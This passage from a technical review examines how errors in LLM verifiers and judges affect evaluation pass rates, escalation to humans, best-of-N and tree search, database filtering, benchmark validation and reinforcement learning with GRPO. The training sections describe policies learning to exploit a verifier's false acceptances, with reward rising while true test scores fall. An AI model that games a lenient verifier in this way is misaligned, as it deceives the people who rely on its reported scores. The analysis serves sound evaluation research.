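| PPI++, each model's own labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

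(The differences are medians over resampled data, so they don't always equal the gap between the two columns.)

The correction with shared error rates enlarged the difference in the wrong direction, because it divides the observed difference by J. This can enlarge a difference but cannot reverse it, so it can't correct a ranking that the raw verdicts have wrong. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval excludes the true difference. Gemma 4 31B, a newer relative of Gemma 3, produced the same reversal when used as the verifier, so bias towards a verifier's own model family does not explain it.

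Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, with intervals, before sharing a calibration set. This check can still miss problems. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large's J did not differ statistically significantly between the two models, and Gemma's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Checking the error rates also requires labels for each model, so much of the labelling that reuse was meant to avoid has to be done anyway.

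### How many human labels a verifier can save

Even an ideal correction can extract only so much information from imperfect verdicts. Let ρ be the correlation between verdicts and reference labels, each scored as 1 or 0. Dorner and colleagues prove that verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

however many verdicts one collects. For the example verifier, ρ² is 0.19, so 200 labels are worth at most 248.

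Their main result is that this factor cannot exceed two when the verifier's agreement with the reference labels is no higher than the pass rate of the model it grades. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 1,000 items, and the verifier also makes 10 mistakes. Its verdicts are most informative if it catches all 10 failures and also rejects 10 good responses. Even then, half of its rejections are wrong, ρ² is 0.495, and the factor is 1.98.

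A verifier can therefore become less useful as the models it grades improve. With GPT-5.4's error rates in Gandalf, the factor would be up to 2.2 for a model with a pass rate of 85%, but only 1.4 for one at 95%.

On MMLU and on a set of chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the verifier's probability instead of its yes/no verdict raised the factor somewhat, but not above two for the strongest models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in its simulations had the same effect as having about 1.5 times as many labels.

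The limit assumes that people label a random sample of items. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item where the verifier's verdicts predict those ratings poorly, though Dorner and colleagues found that dividing items into groups rarely gave more than a factor of two either. Tasks where checking is much easier than doing are a more promising exception. If the verifier makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to ten. This may apply to many constraints. For example, confirming that a report contains a required table is easier than writing the report.

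### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

None of these corrections can identify which individual verdicts are wrong. A developer deciding whether to publish or block a particular reply needs the probability that the reply satisfies the constraint and a threshold above which to publish it.

Let q be that probability. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a false acceptance, and rejecting has an expected cost of q times the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is cheaper when

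q > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally harmful, and 0.9 if approving a wrong drug dose is nine times as harmful as blocking a right one.

A system can also send an output to a person instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a false acceptance has a loss of 9, a false rejection has a loss of 1, and a human review has a loss of 0.2 and always gives the right answer. Let q be the probability that the output satisfies the constraint. Accepting has a lower expected loss than review only if 9 × (1 − q) is below 0.2, which means q must be above about 0.98. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than review only if q is below 0.2. Outputs with q between these two thresholds should go to a person.

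### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

These thresholds work only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that the constraint is satisfied in about 70% of the cases where the verifier gives a probability of 0.7. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested the calibration of Jev, a verifier that returns the probability that a source supports a claim without generating any text. Jev's probabilities differed from the actual rates by about 10 percentage points on average, but the gap was widest where its confidence was highest. Claims that it gave a probability of about 0.05 were supported 29% of the time. With the costs above, a developer would reject those claims automatically, even though sending them to a person would cost less.

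Token probabilities from general language models can be far worse. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write its analysis and then its verdict in a fixed format. The verdict's probability was above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases, so it could hardly separate right verdicts from wrong ones. In three Qwen3.5 models, the probability tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. As of March 2026, Anthropic did not provide token probabilities for any Claude model, and OpenAI hid them whenever its models reasoned.

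One alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's stated confidence can be well calibrated when its token probabilities are not, or the reverse. On 490 comparisons of two responses, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found an average error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. But *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found almost no difference for GPT-4 Turbo, with errors of about 0.22 for both. A developer would have to test both methods on their own verifier and task.

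Calibration alone is not enough for deciding which verdicts to send to a person. The example verifier is right 87.6% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every verdict a confidence of 0.876, but those identical scores couldn't be used to choose which verdicts to check.

Qi and colleagues instead look for signs of error in the written analysis. Their method measures how many reasoning steps support the verdict, how evenly the individual findings are split, and whether the quotations appear in the source. A simple statistical model, fitted to human labels, turns these measurements into a confidence score. When GPT-5.4-mini checked details in job-related texts, sending the least certain 22.9% of verdicts to people would have caught 87.7% of the errors. Accuracy was 83.7% on all verdicts and 97.1% on those not sent to people. The signals were weaker on public test sets,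 and they helped little when the task was to judge whether a text promised too much.

### Escalation with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues showed how to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate, even if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated. Their method is for comparisons of two responses and has five steps:

1. Choose a target, such as at most 10% disagreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.
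2. Have people label a calibration set, and record the verifier's verdict and confidence for each item.
3. Start with a very high confidence threshold. Count the wrong verdicts above it, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for the size of the sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound exceeds the target.
5. Accept new verdicts above the final threshold. Pass the rest to a stronger model with its own threshold, and abstain if no model is confident enough.

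The upper bound in step 3 makes the method cautious. With a 10% target and a 10% risk, 5 errors in 100 verdicts are acceptable because the bound is about 9.1%. Six errors are too many, although the observed error rate is only 6%.

Jung and colleagues compute the confidence score by showing the model examples of several annotators' past choices, asking it to judge as each annotator would, and averaging the probabilities. This reduced GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 on one test set. A better score lets the system accept more verdicts under the same guarantee.

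They tested the method on chatbot comparisons with a target of 85% agreement with people, choosing thresholds on 500 labelled items and repeating this over 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. The full system, which tried Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 first, gave a verdict on 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91.0% of the splits, consistent with the 10% risk of missing it that they had allowed. When they chose GPT-4 Turbo's threshold from the observed error rate instead of an upper bound on that rate, it met the target in only 54.4% of the splits. People also disagreed with each other more on the comparisons where the system abstained, so it seems to have abstained on many of the contested ones.

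The guarantee requires the calibration items to be a random sample of the same kind of cases that the system will judge later. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots and tested on others, the target still held more than 90% of the time, but a new subject or a new kind of constraint could be a larger change. The search also relies on errors tending to become more common as the threshold falls. The guarantee covers only agreement with the reference labels, which may themselves be uncertain.

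A more serious limitation for yes/no constraints is that the guarantee covers only the average error rate over all accepted verdicts. If 95% of constraints are satisfied, a verifier that confidently answers yes every time has an error rate of 5%, so it would meet a 10% target without catching any violations. A developer who cares about violations should set a separate limit on the error rate among yes verdicts, or on the share of violations that the system marks as satisfied.

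*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the approach to single verdicts on whether an answer is correct. When the verifier is uncertain, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still uncertain, it refers the case to a person. The paper's proof holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the standard version of the method tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts. Some pairs will look safe by chance, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs tried.

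Dorner and colleagues point out that abstaining can also distort a pass rate. Suppose 850 of 1,000 constraints are satisfied and a verifier abstains on 100 of them, 60 of which are violated. Even if all its other verdicts are right, the pass rate on the remaining 900 is 90%, while the rate for all 1,000 is 85%. The pass rate therefore has to include the human verdicts on the 100 referred cases.

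## Searching and filtering with an imperfect verifier

A search returns one particular candidate, so correcting a pass rate doesn't help it. The simplest search draws candidates from a model, called the *generator*, until the verifier accepts one.

### The chance that an accepted candidate is good

Let g be the share of candidates that satisfy the constraint. A random candidate is good and accepted with probability g × sensitivity, and bad and accepted with probability (1 − g) × (1 − specificity). Therefore

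share of accepted candidates that are good = g × sensitivity / [g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × (1 − specificity)]

If 20% of candidates are good, filtering with the example verifier, which has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.40, raises the share of good candidates among those accepted to only 28.6% (0.192 / (0.192 + 0.48)). With a specificity of 0.95, the share would be 82.8%.

A larger budget of draws doesn't make the result more likely to be good, because the search stops at the first accepted candidate. That candidate is a random member of the accepted group, whichever draw it came from, and 71.4% of that group is bad. A larger budget only lowers the chance of finding nothing. That chance is already small, because the example verifier accepts 67% of all candidates and the search takes 1.5 draws on average.

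A yes verdict multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 1.6 for the example verifier and 19.2 with the higher specificity. A verifier with a sensitivity of 0.48 and a specificity of 0.975 also has a ratio of 19.2. The candidates it accepts are just as likely to be good, but the search takes 8.6 draws on average instead of 4.3. So when candidates are easy to produce, a very strict verifier can work well for search even if it rejects half of the good ones.

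### When more attempts make things worse

The formula describes a single problem with a fixed share of good candidates. When problems vary in difficulty, extra attempts can do harm. Suppose a generator attempts 1,000 problems. Each attempt has a 90% chance of being right on 500 of them and no chance on the other 500. The verifier has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.95, and if it accepts nothing within the attempt limit, the system returns no answer.

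| Attempts allowed | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 | 28 | 404 |
| 2 | 489 | 52 | 437 |
| 3 | 496 | 74 | 422 |
| 5 | 497 | 116 | 381 |
| Unlimited | 497 | 503 | −6 |

The generator solves almost all the easy problems within two attempts. Further attempts mostly give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer to a problem the generator can't solve. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is two attempts.

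In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as "Inference Scaling fLaws"), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real programs. They used the ordinary unit tests of two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as verifiers, and much larger hidden test suites to determine which programs were correct. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers and passed, because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

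Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

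False acceptances rose much more slowly with the number of attempts for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The unit tests in this study never rejected a correct program, whereas language models can. This difference doesn't affect the ceiling, which comes from false acceptances.

### Ranking candidates by score

Many verifiers return a score as well as a yes or no, so a search can be more selective by accepting only candidates with the top score. Suppose a verifier gives its top score to 10% of good candidates and 0.5% of bad ones. If 20% of candidates are good, then 83% of those with the top score are good, regardless of how many of the verifier's yes verdicts are correct overall. The search needs about 42 draws on average to find a candidate with the top score.

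*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the limits of this approach using the *ROC curve*, which plots the share of good candidates accepted against the share of bad ones accepted as the cut-off moves. With a very large budget, accuracy depends only on the steepness of the curve at its strictest end, which is the ratio of these two shares when only the very highest scores are accepted. That ratio replaces sensitivity / (1 − specificity) in the formula above. Ranking therefore changes the accuracy ceiling, and can remove it if some good candidates score higher than every bad one.

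Keeping only the candidates with the verifier's top score can also lower the share that are good. If 20% of all candidates were good, and the verifier gave its top score to 1% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones, only 11% of the top-scoring candidates would be good. This could happen if the verifier gave its top score mostly to polished answers containing a mistake it fails to detect.

The same limit applies to *best-of-N*, which draws a fixed number of candidates and returns the one with the highest score. With the same average number of draws, stopping at the first candidate above a cut-off does at least as well, provided the ROC curve is concave. Using the example verifier's yes/no verdicts, best-of-2 with ties broken at random returns a good candidate 25.8% of the time, while taking the first accepted candidate does so 28.6% of the time and needs only 1.5 draws on average. Best-of-2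 draws a second candidate even when the verifier accepts the first, and returns a candidate even when the verifier rejects both.

A trial with few draws can't show the highest accuracy a verifier makes possible with many. Accuracy depends on how the verifier treats its lowest-scoring candidates when there are few draws, and on how it treats its highest-scoring ones when there are many. On a set of school mathematics problems, Dorner and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B worked equally well as verifiers with few draws but not with many. A developer who chose the cheaper model after a small trial would have missed this difference.

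Large budgets can still be worthwhile. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) report that performance kept improving as they scaled up random sampling and had the model check its own answers. With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed o1-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, on reasoning tasks. This result is consistent with the theory if the highest scores went mostly to right answers.

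### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

A verifier's specificity, treated as fixed so far, also depends on which model made the mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge all 15 models' answers without seeing the correct ones. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

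Suppose half of the candidates are good and the verifier has a sensitivity of 0.95. With a specificity of 0.68, 75% of the candidates it accepts are good. If specificity falls to 0.17, only 53% are, which is barely better than the 50% expected without a verifier.

Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on the same problems, so the fall doesn't come from stronger models failing only on harder ones. Their case studies suggest instead that a weak model's errors are easier to detect because its wrong solutions often contradict themselves. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. Faulty reference labels could also explain some of the fall, because a strong model's few recorded errors are more likely to include right answers that the key marks wrong. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which 16.4% of a model's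 supposedly wrong answers were correct, but mislabelling at that rate could hardly account for a drop of 51 points.

Filtering therefore helped weak and mid-strength generators most. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. With the strongest generators, replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o helped little, because both missed most of the errors. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and a verifier much stronger than the generator would presumably do better. Anyone who upgrades the generator but keeps the verifier should remeasure the verifier's specificity, even if the generator has had no chance to learn which errors the verifier misses.

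Problem difficulty also affects verifiers' error rates, mostly on right answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that verifiers in these experiments rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems, where people most want to use search, they reject right answers that differ from their own wrong ones.

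Using a verifier from another developer may help somewhat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which covers 37 models and nine benchmarks, found that verification is more effective across model families than within them. This fits the evidence that verifiers are lenient with mistakes in their own answers.

### Plans with ten constraints

A plan usually has to satisfy several constraints. Suppose there are ten, the example verifier judges each one separately with independent errors, and the search keeps a plan only if all ten verdicts are yes. A compliant plan passes with probability 0.96¹⁰, or 66%. A plan that violates one constraint passes if the verifier accepts both the nine satisfied constraints and the violated one, which happens with probability 0.96⁹ × 0.60, or 42%.

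The next table adds three other verifiers. The last two rows use the error rates that Dücker and colleagues measured for the Gandalf verifier on investment-banking files.

| Verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accepted candidates that are good, one constraint, 20% good at the start | Compliant ten-constraint plan passes | Plan with one violation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example verifier | 0.96 | 0.40 | 28.6% | 66% | 42% |
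| Same, higher specificity | 0.96 | 0.95 | 82.8% | 66% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 in Gandalf | 0.905 | 0.955 | 83.4% | 37% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol in Gandalf | 0.837 | 0.973 | 88.6% | 17% | 0.5% |

GPT-6.1-Sol had the lower balanced accuracy of the two Gandalf models, but it is the better one for a search with no limit on the number of candidates. It would be a poor choice for checking a single existing plan because, with ten constraints, it would reject about five out of six compliant plans. Both rows hold only if the error rates from the banking files carry over to other candidates, which the results on stronger generators make doubtful.

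The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a verifier that misreads a plan, or reads it generously, may misjudge several constraints at once. In the extreme case, one lenient or strict reading determines all ten verdicts. A compliant plan then passes 96% of the time, and a plan with one or more violations passes 60% of the time. With independent errors, a plan with five violations would pass only 6% of the time.

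Correlated errors therefore make the verifier more likely to accept compliant plans, but also plans that violate many constraints. Suppose candidate plans satisfy each of ten constraints independently with probability 0.85, so about 20% satisfy all ten. Among the plans the example verifier accepts, 35% are compliant if its errors are independent and 28% if they are fully correlated.

### Self-critique in planning

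A system can also send a rejected plan back for revision instead of generating a new one. Often the same model writes, judges and revises the plan. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it has to assign colours so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it has to find a series of moves that rearranges a set of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised.

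In the self-critique runs, GPT-4 proposed an answer, a separate call to GPT-4 judged and criticised it, and GPT-4 tried again using the whole history. This continued for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a *sound checker*, a program whose verdicts are always right, replaced the critic. The first four columns give the percentage of problems solved, and the last two give GPT-4's error rates as a verifier, measured separately.

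| Domain | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound checker, yes/no feedback | Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 95.8 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 97.1 | 0.5 |

Self-critique made results worse in three of the four domains, while the sound checker improved them in all four. The harm came largely from false rejections. When a search draws fresh candidates, a false rejection only means drawing another one. In self-critique, GPT-4 instead revised a correct answer into a worse one and often ran out of rounds. In graph colouring, its verdicts were useless in any case, since it accepted 4.2% of correct colourings and 6.5% of incorrect ones.

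Most of the benefit came from making many guesses and having a checker that was never wrong, rather than from the content of the criticism. In the runs with 15 fresh attempts, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time, with no feedback, and did about as well as with yes/no feedback. Naming the first error raised the Blocksworld score from 60 to 87 but made almost no difference in the other domains.

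Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results without a sound checker. Their prompt gives the critic the definition of every action, including its preconditions (what must be true before the action) and its effects. The critic then goes through the plan in order:

1. Take the next action and list its preconditions.
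2. Check each one against the current state.
3. If they all hold, write out the state that the action produces, and go on to the next action.
4. At the end, check whether the final state meets the goal.

With this procedure, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. On a hard delivery-planning task, Gemini improved from 18.9% to 32.8%. Taking a majority vote of five critiques brought the Blocksworld results close to those with a perfect checker, which means that many of the critic's remaining errors there must have varied from call to call. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

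The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Self-critique helped in Blocksworld even in the earlier study, and the later one used stronger models and examined only planning tasks with explicit rules. The procedure turns one hard judgement ("is this plan correct?") into many easy ones. It is less clear how to do this for a constraint such as "the itinerary suits a family with small children". *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems.

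### Judging unfinished solutions

*Tree search* uses the verifier before a solution is complete. It proposes several next steps, scores the partial solutions, extends the most promising one, and returns to another if its score drops. This can save a lot of computation, because the search does not have to finish solutions that went wrong early. But the verifier makes many more decisions, and a false rejection near the start can eliminate every good solution that begins with the rejected steps.

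Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a verifier has to be for tree search to outperform a simpler method, which is to write several complete solutions and pick the one with the highest score. They simulated verifiers that returned the right score with a chosen probability and the opposite score otherwise. CodeLlama 13B wrote database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. Tree search did worse than the simpler method when the simulated verifier was right at most 80% of the time. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to do better, but it was at least 10 to 20 times slower.

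Most real verifiers of the time were not good enough. Given a correct and an incorrect program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher in 93.8% of cases on the mathematics problems, but in only about 76% on the two sets of database queries. Showing verifiers the results of running a query improved them by up to 30 points, but tree search still brought only negligible gains. The 90% figure comes from one search method and one small generator, so it is at most a rough guide.

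A later paper, *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), reports a more favourable result. It compared methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, allowing each method 64 calls to the same verifier, or 64 samples for the majority vote.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 30.6% |
| Best of 64 complete solutions | 42.4% |
| Most common of 64 answers, no verifier | 44.6% |
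| Beam search, keeping the four best partial solutions | 51.8% |

The verifier was much more useful for judging partial solutions than complete ones, where it did slightly worse than taking the most common answer. The paper's own method, which makes its calls where they seem most useful, reached 55.2% with about 45 calls.

Search still needs a good verifier. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) replaced a verifier trained to judge reasoning steps with Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from 2024, and all the search methods scored substantially lower. Neither result is strong evidence about the best verifiers of late 2026, which might exceed the 90% mark on many tasks.

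Small verifier errors can add up over a long solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a generator writes a long string of the letters a, b and c, and the constraint forbids c. The verifier estimates how likely each partial string is to end well, but overrates strings that end in "a". Suppose it overrates them by 10%. At each step, the search picks "a" with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,240 a's, whereas with an accurate verifier the number would almost always be between 4,900 and 5,100. Every string still satisfies the constraint, but the search produces a quite different range of strings. In a real task, that might mean plans that all share a feature the verifier overrates.

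Rohatgi and colleagues address this by letting the search backtrack at random. At each point, it may add a step or erase the last one, with probabilities that depend on the verifier's estimates. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, this stops the distortion from growing with length. It also helps when the verifier detects a mistake one step late, since a search that never backtracks could not undo it. However, the method corrects errors about partial solutions and still relies on a correct judgement of the finished one, so it does not remove the ceiling imposed by false acceptances.

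### Database queries with a model as the filter

A search needs only one good candidate, but a filter must keep every match, so each false rejection permanently loses a matching record. Suppose a company asks which of 10,000 customer complaints describe a billing error, and 2,000 do. The example verifier would return 1,920 of these, along with 4,800 that do not describe a billing error.

*Semantic Operators* (2024) introduces LOTUS, a system for database queries whose conditions are written in ordinary language. Having a strong model read every record is expensive, so LOTUS first scores each record with a cheaper method, such as a small model. It accepts records that score above a high threshold, rejects those below a low one, and sends only the rest to the strong model. It sets both thresholds using a sample labelled by the strong model. In the evaluation, which used an accuracy target of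 0.9 and allowed a 20% chance of missing it, the optimised queries cost up to 1,000 times less than the most careful method.

The target is defined by agreement with the strong model, so it doesn't account for that model's own mistakes. If the strong model had the example verifier's error rates, only 28.6% of the complaints it accepted would concern billing. A query could meet a 90% precision target (the strong model would accept at least 90% of the returned records) even if only about 26% of the returned records were real matches. With GPT-5.4's error rates from Gandalf, the figure would be about 75%.

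*ACTIS* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also questions whether the guarantee holds as stated. It points out that the LOTUS paper gives no formal proof and that the released code estimates precision incorrectly. The labelled sample deliberately over-represents high-scoring records, and the code does not adjust for this.

For example, suppose 1,000 records score above a threshold, 100 of them very high and 900 moderately. If 95% of the very high-scoring records match and 80% of the moderate ones do, the true precision is 81.5%. A sample of 50 records from each group would give an estimate of 87.5%. *ACTIS* also lists possible problems in four other systems, but does not test how much each problem contributes to the failures it observed. A developer could check a particular query more directly by having people label a random sample of the records it returned and another of those it left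 out.

### Filtering a benchmark with the kind of model it tests

A filter can also bias what remains. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied grammar tests made of sentence pairs, with one sentence meant to be acceptable and the other not. A language model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Some items are faulty because native speakers don't prefer the intended sentence, so benchmark builders have people check the items. Tang and Qu tested whether language models could do the checking instead, using 348 English pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, all with published judgements from individual speakers.

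When asked to choose the better sentence in the English pairs, three recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the human majority 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person caught 47%. These catch rates are imprecise because only 19 of the English pairs were faulty.

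Rating each sentence separately caught more faulty pairs but also flagged many good ones. Tang and Qu had committed in advance to testing the best of these filters, which used Gemini's ratings. On the French data, it removed 85 of the 112 faulty pairs, along with 341 good ones.

The 341 good pairs it removed were not a random selection. Six of the seven model validators (three models with two methods each, plus a panel) flagged a pair in which 92% of the Quebec speakers preferred "Les copinages ont occupé la moitié de l'émission!" to the same sentence with the English word "plugs". Only two of the ten open models in the study got this pair right.

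The filter removed good pairs that people find clear but models tend to get wrong. Across both languages, the ten models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the good pairs it flagged than on those it accepted. Removing everything it flagged raised their accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random.

Some of this reflects ordinary difficulty, since pairs that a single human judge got "wrong" were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points. But the gap was 5.2 to 18.5 points larger for each of the seven model validators, so the validators and the tested models seem to share weaknesses that people don't have. Tang and Qu then repeated the study on 756 Dutch pairs, with every detail of the method fixed in advance, and found a gap of 13.4 points.

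The ranking of the ten models hardly changed under any filter, with at most two of the 45 pairs swapping places. A model-filtered benchmark can therefore still show which of two models is better at grammar, but it will make both look closer to native speakers than they are.

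## Training a model on an imperfect verifier's verdicts

Training, unlike search, changes the model that writes the responses. If the verifier wrongly accepts a certain kind of response, the model can learn to write more responses of that kind. An error that affects 1% of responses at the start of training may therefore affect most of them by the end.

### From verdicts to updates

Most of the studies below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) or a close variant of it. With a rubric, one training step goes as follows:

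1. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, for example 16.
2. The verifier judges each response against every constraint in the rubric. The response's reward is the weighted share of constraints that it meets according to the verifier.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
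4. An update makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely, and those of responses with negative advantages less likely. A rule called *clipping* limits how far one round of updates can push a token's probability.

Suppose a group has four responses and the rubric has one constraint, which only the first two responses satisfy. With correct verdicts, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the verifier wrongly accepts the third response, the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, so training encourages the bad response as much as the good ones. If the verifier accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

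### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the constraint is satisfied, and not on anything else about the response. Let r be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. As with pass rates,

expected verdict = (1 − specificity) + J × r

The expected group average has the same form, with the average of r in place of r. Subtracting it removes the term 1 − specificity:

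expected verdict − expected group average = J × (r − average r)

Errors of this kind therefore multiply the average learning signal by J. If half of the responses in a group are good, a perfect verifier would score a good response 0.5 above the group average. The example verifier, whose J is 0.36, scores it 0.18 above the group average, on average.

The policy should then improve when J is positive, drift when J is zero, and get worse when J is negative. *Checking the Checkers* found this pattern in code generation experiments, except that false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J. At a J of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

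The result is exact only before the division by the standard deviation. Suppose one response out of 16 is good. With correct verdicts, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.24, and the good response has an advantage of 3.9. The example verifier accepts about ten of the 16, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.48. The good response's expected advantage falls to about 0.7, which is 18% of its correct value, compared with 36% before the division.

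The result also fails when updates are clipped. With a typical setting, a positive advantage has no further effect once a token has become 28% more likely than before the update, but a negative advantage can still lower its probability. Beyond that limit, a right verdict and an equally strong wrong one no longer cancel out. For example, if half of all groups had their verdicts reversed, training would on average push such a token back towards its old probability, even though J would be zero and the simple analysis would predict no average push.

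### Three studies that seem to disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three unit tests each. They ran the tests to get verdicts they could treat as correct, then reversed some of these at random in four ways. In two further runs, a language model predicted whether each test would pass. The table shows the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, minus small penalties for badly formatted answers.

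| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, no errors | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 10% of groups have every result reversed | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| 10% of tests reversed for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| 10% of responses have every result reversed | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| 10% of single results reversed | 0.854 | 0.852 |
| 30B model as verifier | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4B model as verifier | 0.704 | 0.652 |

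The model scored 0.487 before training. All four kinds of random error have the same error rate, but errors that affect a whole group seem to do less harm. Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of each advantage, so one group in ten trains the model in the wrong direction and the other nine train it in the right one. Reversing single results puts about five wrong results into a typical group of 16 responses, which can change the order of the responses in almost every group. The comparison is tentative because most of these rows come from only one or two runs.

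Whole-group reversal lowered the score only slightly at rates up to 30%. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score was 0.890 without errors, 0.884 with 20% of groups reversed, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. At 50% it fell to 0.355 and varied greatly between runs. The 95% interval for the effect of 20% reversal runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 points.

The paper's title fits the results with random errors and the 30B verifier better than those with the 4B verifier. With the 4B verifier, the reward kept rising while the score on real tests fell. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of true passes, so false acceptances are the more likely cause. But Plesner and colleagues ran each verifier only once and did not test the two on the same responses.

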